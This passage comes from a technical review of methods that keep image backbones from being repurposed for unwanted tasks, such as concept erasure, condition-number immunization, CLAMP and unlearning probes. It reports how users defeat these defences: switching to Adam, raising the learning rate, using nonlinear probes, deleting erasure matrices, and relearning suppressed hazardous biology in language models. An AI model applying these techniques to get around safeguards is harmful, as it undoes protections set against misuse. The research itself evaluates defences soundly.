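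|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-class task | 1 | 511 | 767 |
| Food-101 | 100 | 412 | 668 |
| Stanford Cars | 195 | 317 | 573 |
| Country211 | 210 | 302 | 558 |

Erasing the car models can therefore remove 38% of the directions in ResNet-18 and 25% in the ViT. INLP could delete up to 195 directions in every round, and at that rate it would run out of directions in the third round for ResNet-18 and the fourth for the ViT. Erasing a harmful task with two broad classes removes far fewer directions than erasing the cars. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the training-based methods, for which a few very different classes could be harder to suppress.

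In practice, a defender will almost certainly find that the measured class means differ in the maximum number of directions, 195. Stanford Cars has only about 42 training photographs per car model, so chance alone produces differences in every direction, even if the true means differ noticeably in far fewer. The defender could erase only the directions with the largest differences and keep the rest for ImageNet, but the guarantee would no longer hold exactly.

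### What the erased directions cost ImageNet

The number of directions erased is a poor guide to accuracy unless we also know what else depends on them. For example, when Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. When they erased the same number of random directions at each layer, the loss stayed at 0.69.

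The formula shows that the part LEACE subtracts from any photograph's features is a combination of differences between the car models' mean features. An ImageNet score stays the same if its weights are perpendicular to all those differences, and changes otherwise. The more two ImageNet categories' means differ in the erased directions, the harder they become to separate.

If all 196 car models in Stanford Cars have the same mean, so does any group of them, and a linear layer can no longer learn to tell convertibles from minivans. ImageNet's final layer is also linear, and its photographs of cars probably differ in much the same ways, so it would probably lose this distinction too. Full erasure cannot preserve such distinctions, but EncoderLock can in principle, by letting the probe keep an accuracy of about 3% on the cars.

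ImageNet has few car categories, so the larger risk to its overall accuracy comes from dogs and kitchen tools, whose differences may lie partly in the same 195 directions. As a rough illustration, if the erased directions were random and the spread within each class were equal in all directions, two classes four standard deviations apart would be about 3.1 apart after erasure in ResNet-18. The best accuracy for that pair would fall from 97.7% to 94.2%. In the ViT, they would be about 3.5 apart, and the best accuracy would be 95.8%. Real features are spread much less evenly, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

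A defender can reduce the loss by computing the whitening matrix $W$ and the mean from ImageNet's photographs. LEACE fitted on car photographs makes the smallest change to the cars' features, but the defender wants the smallest change to ImageNet's. According to Belrose and colleagues' theorem, a matrix guards the cars whenever it sends every column of the cars' $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. This condition doesn't involve $\Sigma_{XX}$, so the defender can use ImageNet's photographs and still guard the cars. The proof that LEACE is optimal still applies, so this makes the smallest average change to ImageNet's features that guards the cars.

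Retraining the ImageNet classifier's final layer on the altered features should also recover some accuracy. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's features for short biographies by removing one direction. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and refitting the classifier raised it to 78.1%.

SPLINCE, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes it, goes further by preserving the covariance between the features and the label of the task to be kept, while guarding against linear prediction of the unwanted label. This is hard to do on ImageNet because its 1,000 class means can differ in all 512 of ResNet-18's feature directions, and no matrix can preserve all 512 while deleting 195.

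### Earlier attempts on images

Before these formulas existed, researchers tried to remove information by adversarial training, in which an encoder learns features that defeat a classifier trained alongside it. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, show that lowering the probability this classifier assigns to the correct class can leave information behind. With three classes and the first one correct, the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) score the same by that measure, but the first still contains information. Their method instead trains the encoder to make the classifier's output as even as possible.

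The method was tested on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The encoder had to preserve the group, such as "fish", and hide the class, such as "shark" or "trout". The encoder was then frozen, and a new two-layer classifier was trained to recover the class.

| Encoder | Group accuracy (%) | Class accuracy, new classifier (%) | One fifth of group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
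| No suppression | 72.0 | 30.7 | 14.4 |
| Standard adversarial training | 71.3 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Even-output method, mild | 71.2 | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Even-output method, strong | 62.0 | 5.0 | 12.4 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the accuracy of recognising an image's group and then always naming the same class from that group. In the strong setting, this would reach 12.4%, but the trained classifier reached only 5.0%. The features evidently supported better accuracy than that, so the strongest suppression figures are partly due to a badly trained classifier. The results in the mild settings are more believable. Class accuracy roughly halved and group accuracy fell by less than one point, but the standard method did slightly better than the new one.

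Ravfogel and colleagues cite the same weakness in adversarial training on text, where a second classifier of the same design could often recover information that the first had missed.

### Probing networks after unlearning

Most of the recent tests on images come from machine unlearning, which aims to make a network behave as though its training data had never included certain classes. For years the usual check was whether the network's own final layer still predicted those classes. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) froze the unlearned networks and trained new linear probes on their features. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 that had to forget 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

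| Network | Forgotten classes, own final layer (%) | Forgotten classes, new probe (%) | Other classes, new probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
| Trained from scratch without the 20 classes | 0.0 | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| UNSIR | 9.7 | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| Random labels, tied final layer | 22.2 | 36.6 | 62.4 |
| UNSIR, tied final layer | 14.4 | 23.0 | 61.3 |

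Training on random labels for the forgotten classes made the original final layer useless for recognizing them, but a new probe still identified them with 58% accuracy. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the final layer, whose weights shift away from the forgotten classes while the features stay clustered by class. They therefore tie each class's weights to the mean of its features, so that training cannot suppress a class without changing the features. Combined with UNSIR, a method that damages the forgotten classes with specially trained noise and then repairs the rest, this reduced probe accuracy by 43 points and lost 3.7 points on the other classes.

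This is the clearest evidence here that training can remove much of what a probe needs with moderate side effects, but the method may be fragile. Gao and colleagues found that UNSIR without tied weights kept about 92% accuracy on the other classes of CIFAR-10. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but measured only 28%. Gao and colleagues' probes also had to separate the 20 forgotten classes from all the others, so a user who cares only about those 20 has an easier task and would probably get higher accuracy.

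The network trained from scratch never saw the 20 classes, yet a probe on its features reached 30% accuracy on them. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes left out, a probe reached 61%. In unlearning, such a network is the ideal result, so *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) compares a probe's accuracy with that of a retrained network instead of with chance. Suppression has a harder target because ResNet-18 was never trained on the 196 car models either, and the defender wants to remove the ability to tell them apart that arises without such training.

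*POUR* (2025) is closest in form to LEACE because it removes a class by projecting the features. It relies on neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained network's features to cluster tightly around one centre per training class, with all the centres equally far apart. In Yong and colleagues' test, the projection version lowered accuracy on one forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 98.7% to zero without lowering accuracy on the other nine. Car models that ImageNet training never separated do not have such centres, so this result provides little evidence about erasing them.

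*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) made networks forget 100 randomly chosen classes from their own training task and found the same gap between outputs and features in a ResNet-50 and in the newer ConvNeXt and Swin. A limited search found no experiment that instead erased a separate task, such as Stanford Cars, from an ImageNet network and reported both a new probe's accuracy and ImageNet accuracy. Such an experiment would take little compute, since LEACE requires only one pass through the photographs and some matrix algebra.

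### Outside the guarantee

Giving classes equal means leaves other differences between them untouched. If a feature is 1 or −1 equally often for one car model and always 0 for another, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can learn the difference, but a classifier with one hidden layer can use the feature's size and ignore its sign. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender in word features fell from 100% to 49.3%, while a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

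Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without ruining the features is infeasible in general. There has been some progress on hiding a single two-valued attribute, a much smaller problem than hiding 196 classes of photographs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that three kinds of nonlinear classifier came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority rate when predicting gender from a set of biographies, while accuracy on professions stayed above 73%.

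The guarantee also holds only for the mixture of photographs used to compute the means. Suppose a feature is 1 for model A and −1 for model B in front views, and the reverse in rear views. With equal numbers of both views, the means coincide, but a user who collects only front views can separate the models perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same problem with gender, which a classifier may recover among nurses even if it cannot across all professions.

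Finally, LEACE treats only one layer. On ResNet-18 it would add a matrix after the final averaging step, and the ReLU just before that step prevents the defender from merging the matrix into the earlier weights. Anyone with the weights can delete the matrix and recover the original features, so LEACE is better suited to an online service, where customers do not have the weights. Belrose and colleagues also describe a procedure for erasing a concept at every layer, fitting each matrix on the output of the layers already treated, but a user with the weights could delete those matrices too. A defender who publishes the weights would have to train the backbone itself until the class means coincide, and would then have to rely on measurements on test photographs, rather than a formula, to show how closely they do.

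## How far suppression holds when the probe or the data change

The inventors of each method ran most of the tests described so far, and they chose how to train the probe. After release, users choose both the training method and the photographs. Li and colleagues measured how much suppression remains when those choices differ from what the defender expected. The image-classifier experiments in their preprint cover the condition-number method and CLAMP. One of the preprint's four authors, Chris Thomas, is also an author of CLAMP, so it is hard to dismiss the CLAMP results as a rival's.

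All the classifier experiments used ResNet-18, with four datasets as unwanted tasks. Li and colleagues trained each probe for 50 passes, by default with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and measured its accuracy every ten passes. For the condition-number method, the defender normally had the same training photographs as the user, which is the best case for the defender.

### Ordinary training

The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, before and after condition-number training. The averages cover the five checkpoints.

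| Unwanted task | Unmodified, average | Altered, average | Unmodified, after 50 passes | Altered, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.28 | 22.67 | 32.95 | 28.08 |
| Food-101 | 47.67 | 45.52 | not given | not given |
| Flowers-102 | 75.16 | 71.15 | 78.11 | 78.73 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 11.72 | 7.78 | 14.70 | 10.81 |

On Flowers-102, as noted earlier, the gap had closed by the fiftieth pass, so the alteration had only delayed the probe.

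The other two gaps hardly closed. On Stanford Cars the gap was 5.6 points on average and 4.9 at the end, and on VMMRdb-196 it was 3.9 points by both measures. Removal would produce a lasting gap, but so would a probe that is far from fully trained. On both datasets, a probe trained with a different optimiser scored higher on the same unmodified network, so plain training had not reached the limit of the features.

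The strength of the suppression also varied between runs. After 50 passes on Stanford Cars, the standard deviation over random seeds was 1.85 points for the altered network, compared with 0.37 for the unmodified one. A defender who releases a single network may therefore release one with weak suppression.

As noted earlier, the CLAMP paper reports much lower scores for the same method on Stanford Cars. This adds to the doubt about the method's strength, even before a user changes the probe or the data.

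Li and colleagues also measured how widely the features spread, using the participation ratio, which does not depend on labels. Immunization lowered it on every dataset:

| Unwanted task | Participation ratio, unmodified | Participation ratio, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 2.02 | 1.49 |
| Food-101 | 2.47 | 1.81 |
| Flowers-102 | 2.26 | 1.39 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 1.76 | 1.23 |

A defender who looked only at the features would have picked the wrong dataset as the best protected. Flowers-102 lost the largest share of its spread with no drop in final accuracy, while Stanford Cars lost the smallest share and its accuracy stayed lower.

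The ratios are also remarkably low for 512 features. ResNet-18's features are never negative, so they have a large average across photographs, and much of the measured spread probably lies in the direction of that average. Subtracting the average before training is routine and would remove most of that spread. The published experiments don't include a probe trained this way.

### A different optimiser

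In most software libraries, switching from SGD to Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, means changing one line of code. Li and colleagues trained the probe with Adam on both the altered and the unmodified networks. The table gives the similarity gap ratio (SGR), which is the percentage of the probe's original accuracy that the alteration removes, and the accuracy gap in percentage points. The gaps, and the SGR for Adam on Stanford Cars, are calculated from the published average accuracies.

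| Unwanted task | SGR, SGD | SGR, Adam | Gap, SGD (points) | Gap, Adam (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | about 14.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Food-101 | 4.65 | 2.92 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 35.58 | 10.09 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

VMMRdb-196 is the most informative case. With SGD, the probe on the altered network reached only 10.8% accuracy after 50 passes, and the gap looked permanent. With Adam, it averaged 15.6% over the five checkpoints, nearly five points higher. More than half of the apparent suppression therefore came from the probe training slowly with SGD.

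The theory behind the method does not cover Adam, because the convergence bound that Zheng and colleagues use assumes one step size for all weights. Adam's separate step sizes can sometimes make up for bad conditioning.

Two small Hessians illustrate when they help:

$$H_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99\\0.99&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition number of $H_1$ is 100, because the second feature is ten times smaller than the first. Step sizes of 1 and 100 for the two weights reach the minimum in a single step. The condition number of $H_2$ is 199, but its two features are equally large and almost identical. The shallow direction is the difference between them. Both weights need the same step size, so choosing the sizes separately gains nothing. Adam sets its step sizes from past gradients rather than the Hessian, but it has roughly the same limitation.

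This may be why the gap on Stanford Cars barely moved. The shallow directions there may be mixtures of many features. The probe's training also included weight decay, which can hold accuracy down however long training lasts. Or the alteration may have removed some detail about cars. Solving for the best squared-error probe, with no penalty, would rule out the first two explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report this test.

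Immunization lowered accuracy on Stanford Cars by 5.6 points, but switching to Adam then raised the altered network's accuracy by 7.8 points.

### A higher learning rate

Li and colleagues had already trained the condition-number method's probe at the best learning rate for each dataset, so they varied the rate only for CLAMP. They raised it from the base rate of 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.1, and each time trained a probe on the unmodified network at the same rate.

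| Unwanted task | SGR at 0.01 | SGR at 0.03 | SGR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 38.05 | 28.50 | 23.19 |
| Flowers-102 | 20.58 | 12.85 | 6.87 |

As long as the steps do not overshoot, a probe's progress depends mainly on the number of steps multiplied by their size, so 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.1 are roughly equivalent to 500 at 0.01. Sarker and colleagues claim that CLAMP withstands thousands of training updates, and this experiment in effect extends the training about tenfold in the same time. CLAMP lost two thirds of its relative effect on Flowers-102 and two fifths on Stanford Cars. Neither series had levelled off, so a still higher rate or longer training might lower the scores further.

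The starting learning rate seems to have been too low for a fair test. In the default CLAMP experiments, the probe on the unmodified network averaged only 15.9% on Stanford Cars and 42.7% on Flowers-102, compared with 28.3% and 75.2% in the condition-number experiments. The unmodified networks may have differed, since Li and colleagues followed each method's original configuration, but training that stopped too early would explain both the low accuracies and the sensitivity to the learning rate.

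SGR can fall even when the gap in accuracy does not narrow. On the cars, an SGR of 38 on an accuracy of 15.9% is a loss of about six points. If the higher rate brought the unmodified network up to 28%, an SGR of 23 would be a loss of about six and a half points. Li and colleagues do not give the accuracies at the higher rates, so CLAMP's effect on the cars, measured in points, may not have shrunk. On Flowers-102 the loss in points did shrink. It was originally about nine points, and an SGR of 6.87 would be a loss of less than seven points even if the unmodified network classified every photograph correctly.

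The theory predicts some sensitivity to the learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proves a lower limit on the loss after a given number of gradient-descent steps. For gradients of a given size, this limit gets weaker as the learning rate rises, up to the point where the steps become unstable. A defender who relies on the limit therefore has to assume something about the user's learning rate.

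The problem also occurs in language models. Rosati and colleagues trained language models to relearn hazardous biology that earlier training had suppressed. With a defence called TAR, 510 steps at the lowest learning rate raised accuracy on a test only from 29% to 31%. At five times that rate, about 126 steps raised it to 61%. Testing only the lowest rate would have made the defence look very strong.

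### Photographs from another source

A defender who wants to block a dangerous task may have no photographs of it, and collecting them could be risky. Li and colleagues therefore gave an image generator, FLUX.2, only the class names and ran the condition-number method on the pictures it generated. ImageNet was still the original task, and the user still trained on real photographs.

| Unwanted task | SGR, real pictures | SGR, synthetic pictures | Unmodified, after 50 passes (%) | Altered with synthetic pictures, after 50 passes (%) |
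|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 20.99 | 6.71 | 32.95 | 33.04 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 | −4.98 | 78.11 | 79.91 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 35.58 | 6.45 | 14.70 | 15.31 |

By the fiftieth pass, the probe on the altered network had caught up with the probe on the original network on all three datasets. The small positive scores for the two car datasets therefore show that the alteration only delayed the probe's learning. On Flowers-102, the alteration made the unwanted task easier, both on average and at the end, and the final gain of 1.8 points is well outside the variation between seeds.

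Wrong details in the generated cars cannot explain this by themselves. The condition-number method ignores labels, so the pictures don't have to show a particular car model accurately enough to recognise. Its success depends on whether the generated pictures vary in the same ways as real ones. For example, a generator might show every car from a flattering angle in good light, while angle and lighting vary much more in real photographs.

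For a linear backbone $\theta$, the ceiling on suppression derived earlier can be turned around to show how much protection carries over. Let $K_S$ be the covariance of the synthetic pictures and $K_R$ that of the real ones. Then

$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_R\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa(\theta^\top K_S\theta)}{\kappa(M)},\qquad M=K_R^{-1/2}K_SK_R^{-1/2}.$$

If the two sets vary in the same proportions, $\kappa(M)$ is 1 and the protection carries over fully. If $\kappa(M)$ is large, the inequality guarantees almost no protection.

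Suppose the squares of brightness and redness sum to 4 and 1, respectively, over the synthetic pictures, but to 100 and 1 over the real ones. The defender's backbone divides brightness by ten. On the synthetic pictures, the condition number rises from 4 to 25, and the defender concludes that the method has worked. On the real pictures, it falls from 100 to 1, so the user's probe trains much faster. Here $\kappa(M)$ is 25, so the inequality guarantees only a condition number of at least 1. Something similar may have happened with the flowers, although this inequality does not hold for a deep network.

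Generated pictures can be useful, since EncoderLock's zero-shot version used them to suppress much of the military-vehicle task. But that method works differently, and its original task had only ten categories.

The classifier experiments don't test the case between these extremes, where the defender has real photographs but not the ones the user will train on. This case is probably the most common in practice. A defender could easily test it by immunizing against one collection of car photographs and training the probe on another.

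Users can also alter their own training photographs. Li and colleagues found that this weakened both methods on all four datasets and in some cases left no suppression.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

Defenders can reply that suppression need not be absolute, and under Zheng and colleagues' definition, immunization only has to make a probe harder to train. The results with Adam do not contradict their theorems, which are about other kinds of update. If a defence makes misuse harder, some users may give up.

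Rosati and colleagues distinguish two situations in which this argument carries very different weight. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the defence, so slower training can help prevent accidental misuse and show that a publisher took precautions, which may matter for its liability. In the security regime, a motivated user looks for a way around the defence, and a result that would be adequate in the safety regime can be worthless. On Stanford Cars, an unsuspecting user who trains with SGD for 50 passes ends up about five points worse off, but on Flowers-102 even this user loses nothing by the end.

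The argument that slower training deters users is weaker for a linear probe than for most kinds of training. Once the user has stored the features, extra passes take very little time, far less than collecting and labelling 8,000 photographs. Slowing the probe therefore adds only to the smallest part of the user's work. To deter someone by adding work, a defence would have to increase the number of photographs needed, and neither Li and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured that on image classifiers.

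Other ways of slowing training may not affect probes. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, enlarges some of a network's weights and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on its output. This makes those weights slow to retrain. But if the enlarged weights and the extra layers are both inside the frozen backbone, the features stay the same and a probe trains just as before.

With Adam, the condition-number method still lowered probe accuracy by more than two points on only one of the four datasets, Stanford Cars. Even on the unmodified network, the probe reached only 36% there, so anyone who needed a dependable classifier would have wanted a better backbone anyway. On Flowers-102, where the unmodified network was accurate enough to be useful, the method lowered accuracy by less than one point.

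Even so, some suppression persisted. Under the condition-number method, the gap on Stanford Cars remained after a change of optimiser. Under CLAMP, a substantial relative loss remained after a tenfold increase in the learning rate. Either result could mean that training removed some information. However, the classifier results don't include ImageNet accuracy for the altered networks, so it is unclear whether this lasting suppression also reduced accuracy there. They also don't include an unrelated task, which would show whether the features had become worse in general.

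Li and colleagues did not test a vision transformer either. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the unwanted task's condition number rose much more on a transformer than on ResNet-18, so a probe trained by plain gradient descent should slow down more on the transformer. Adam's ability to recover most of the difference depends on whether the shallow directions line up with single features, and the published condition numbers don't show this.
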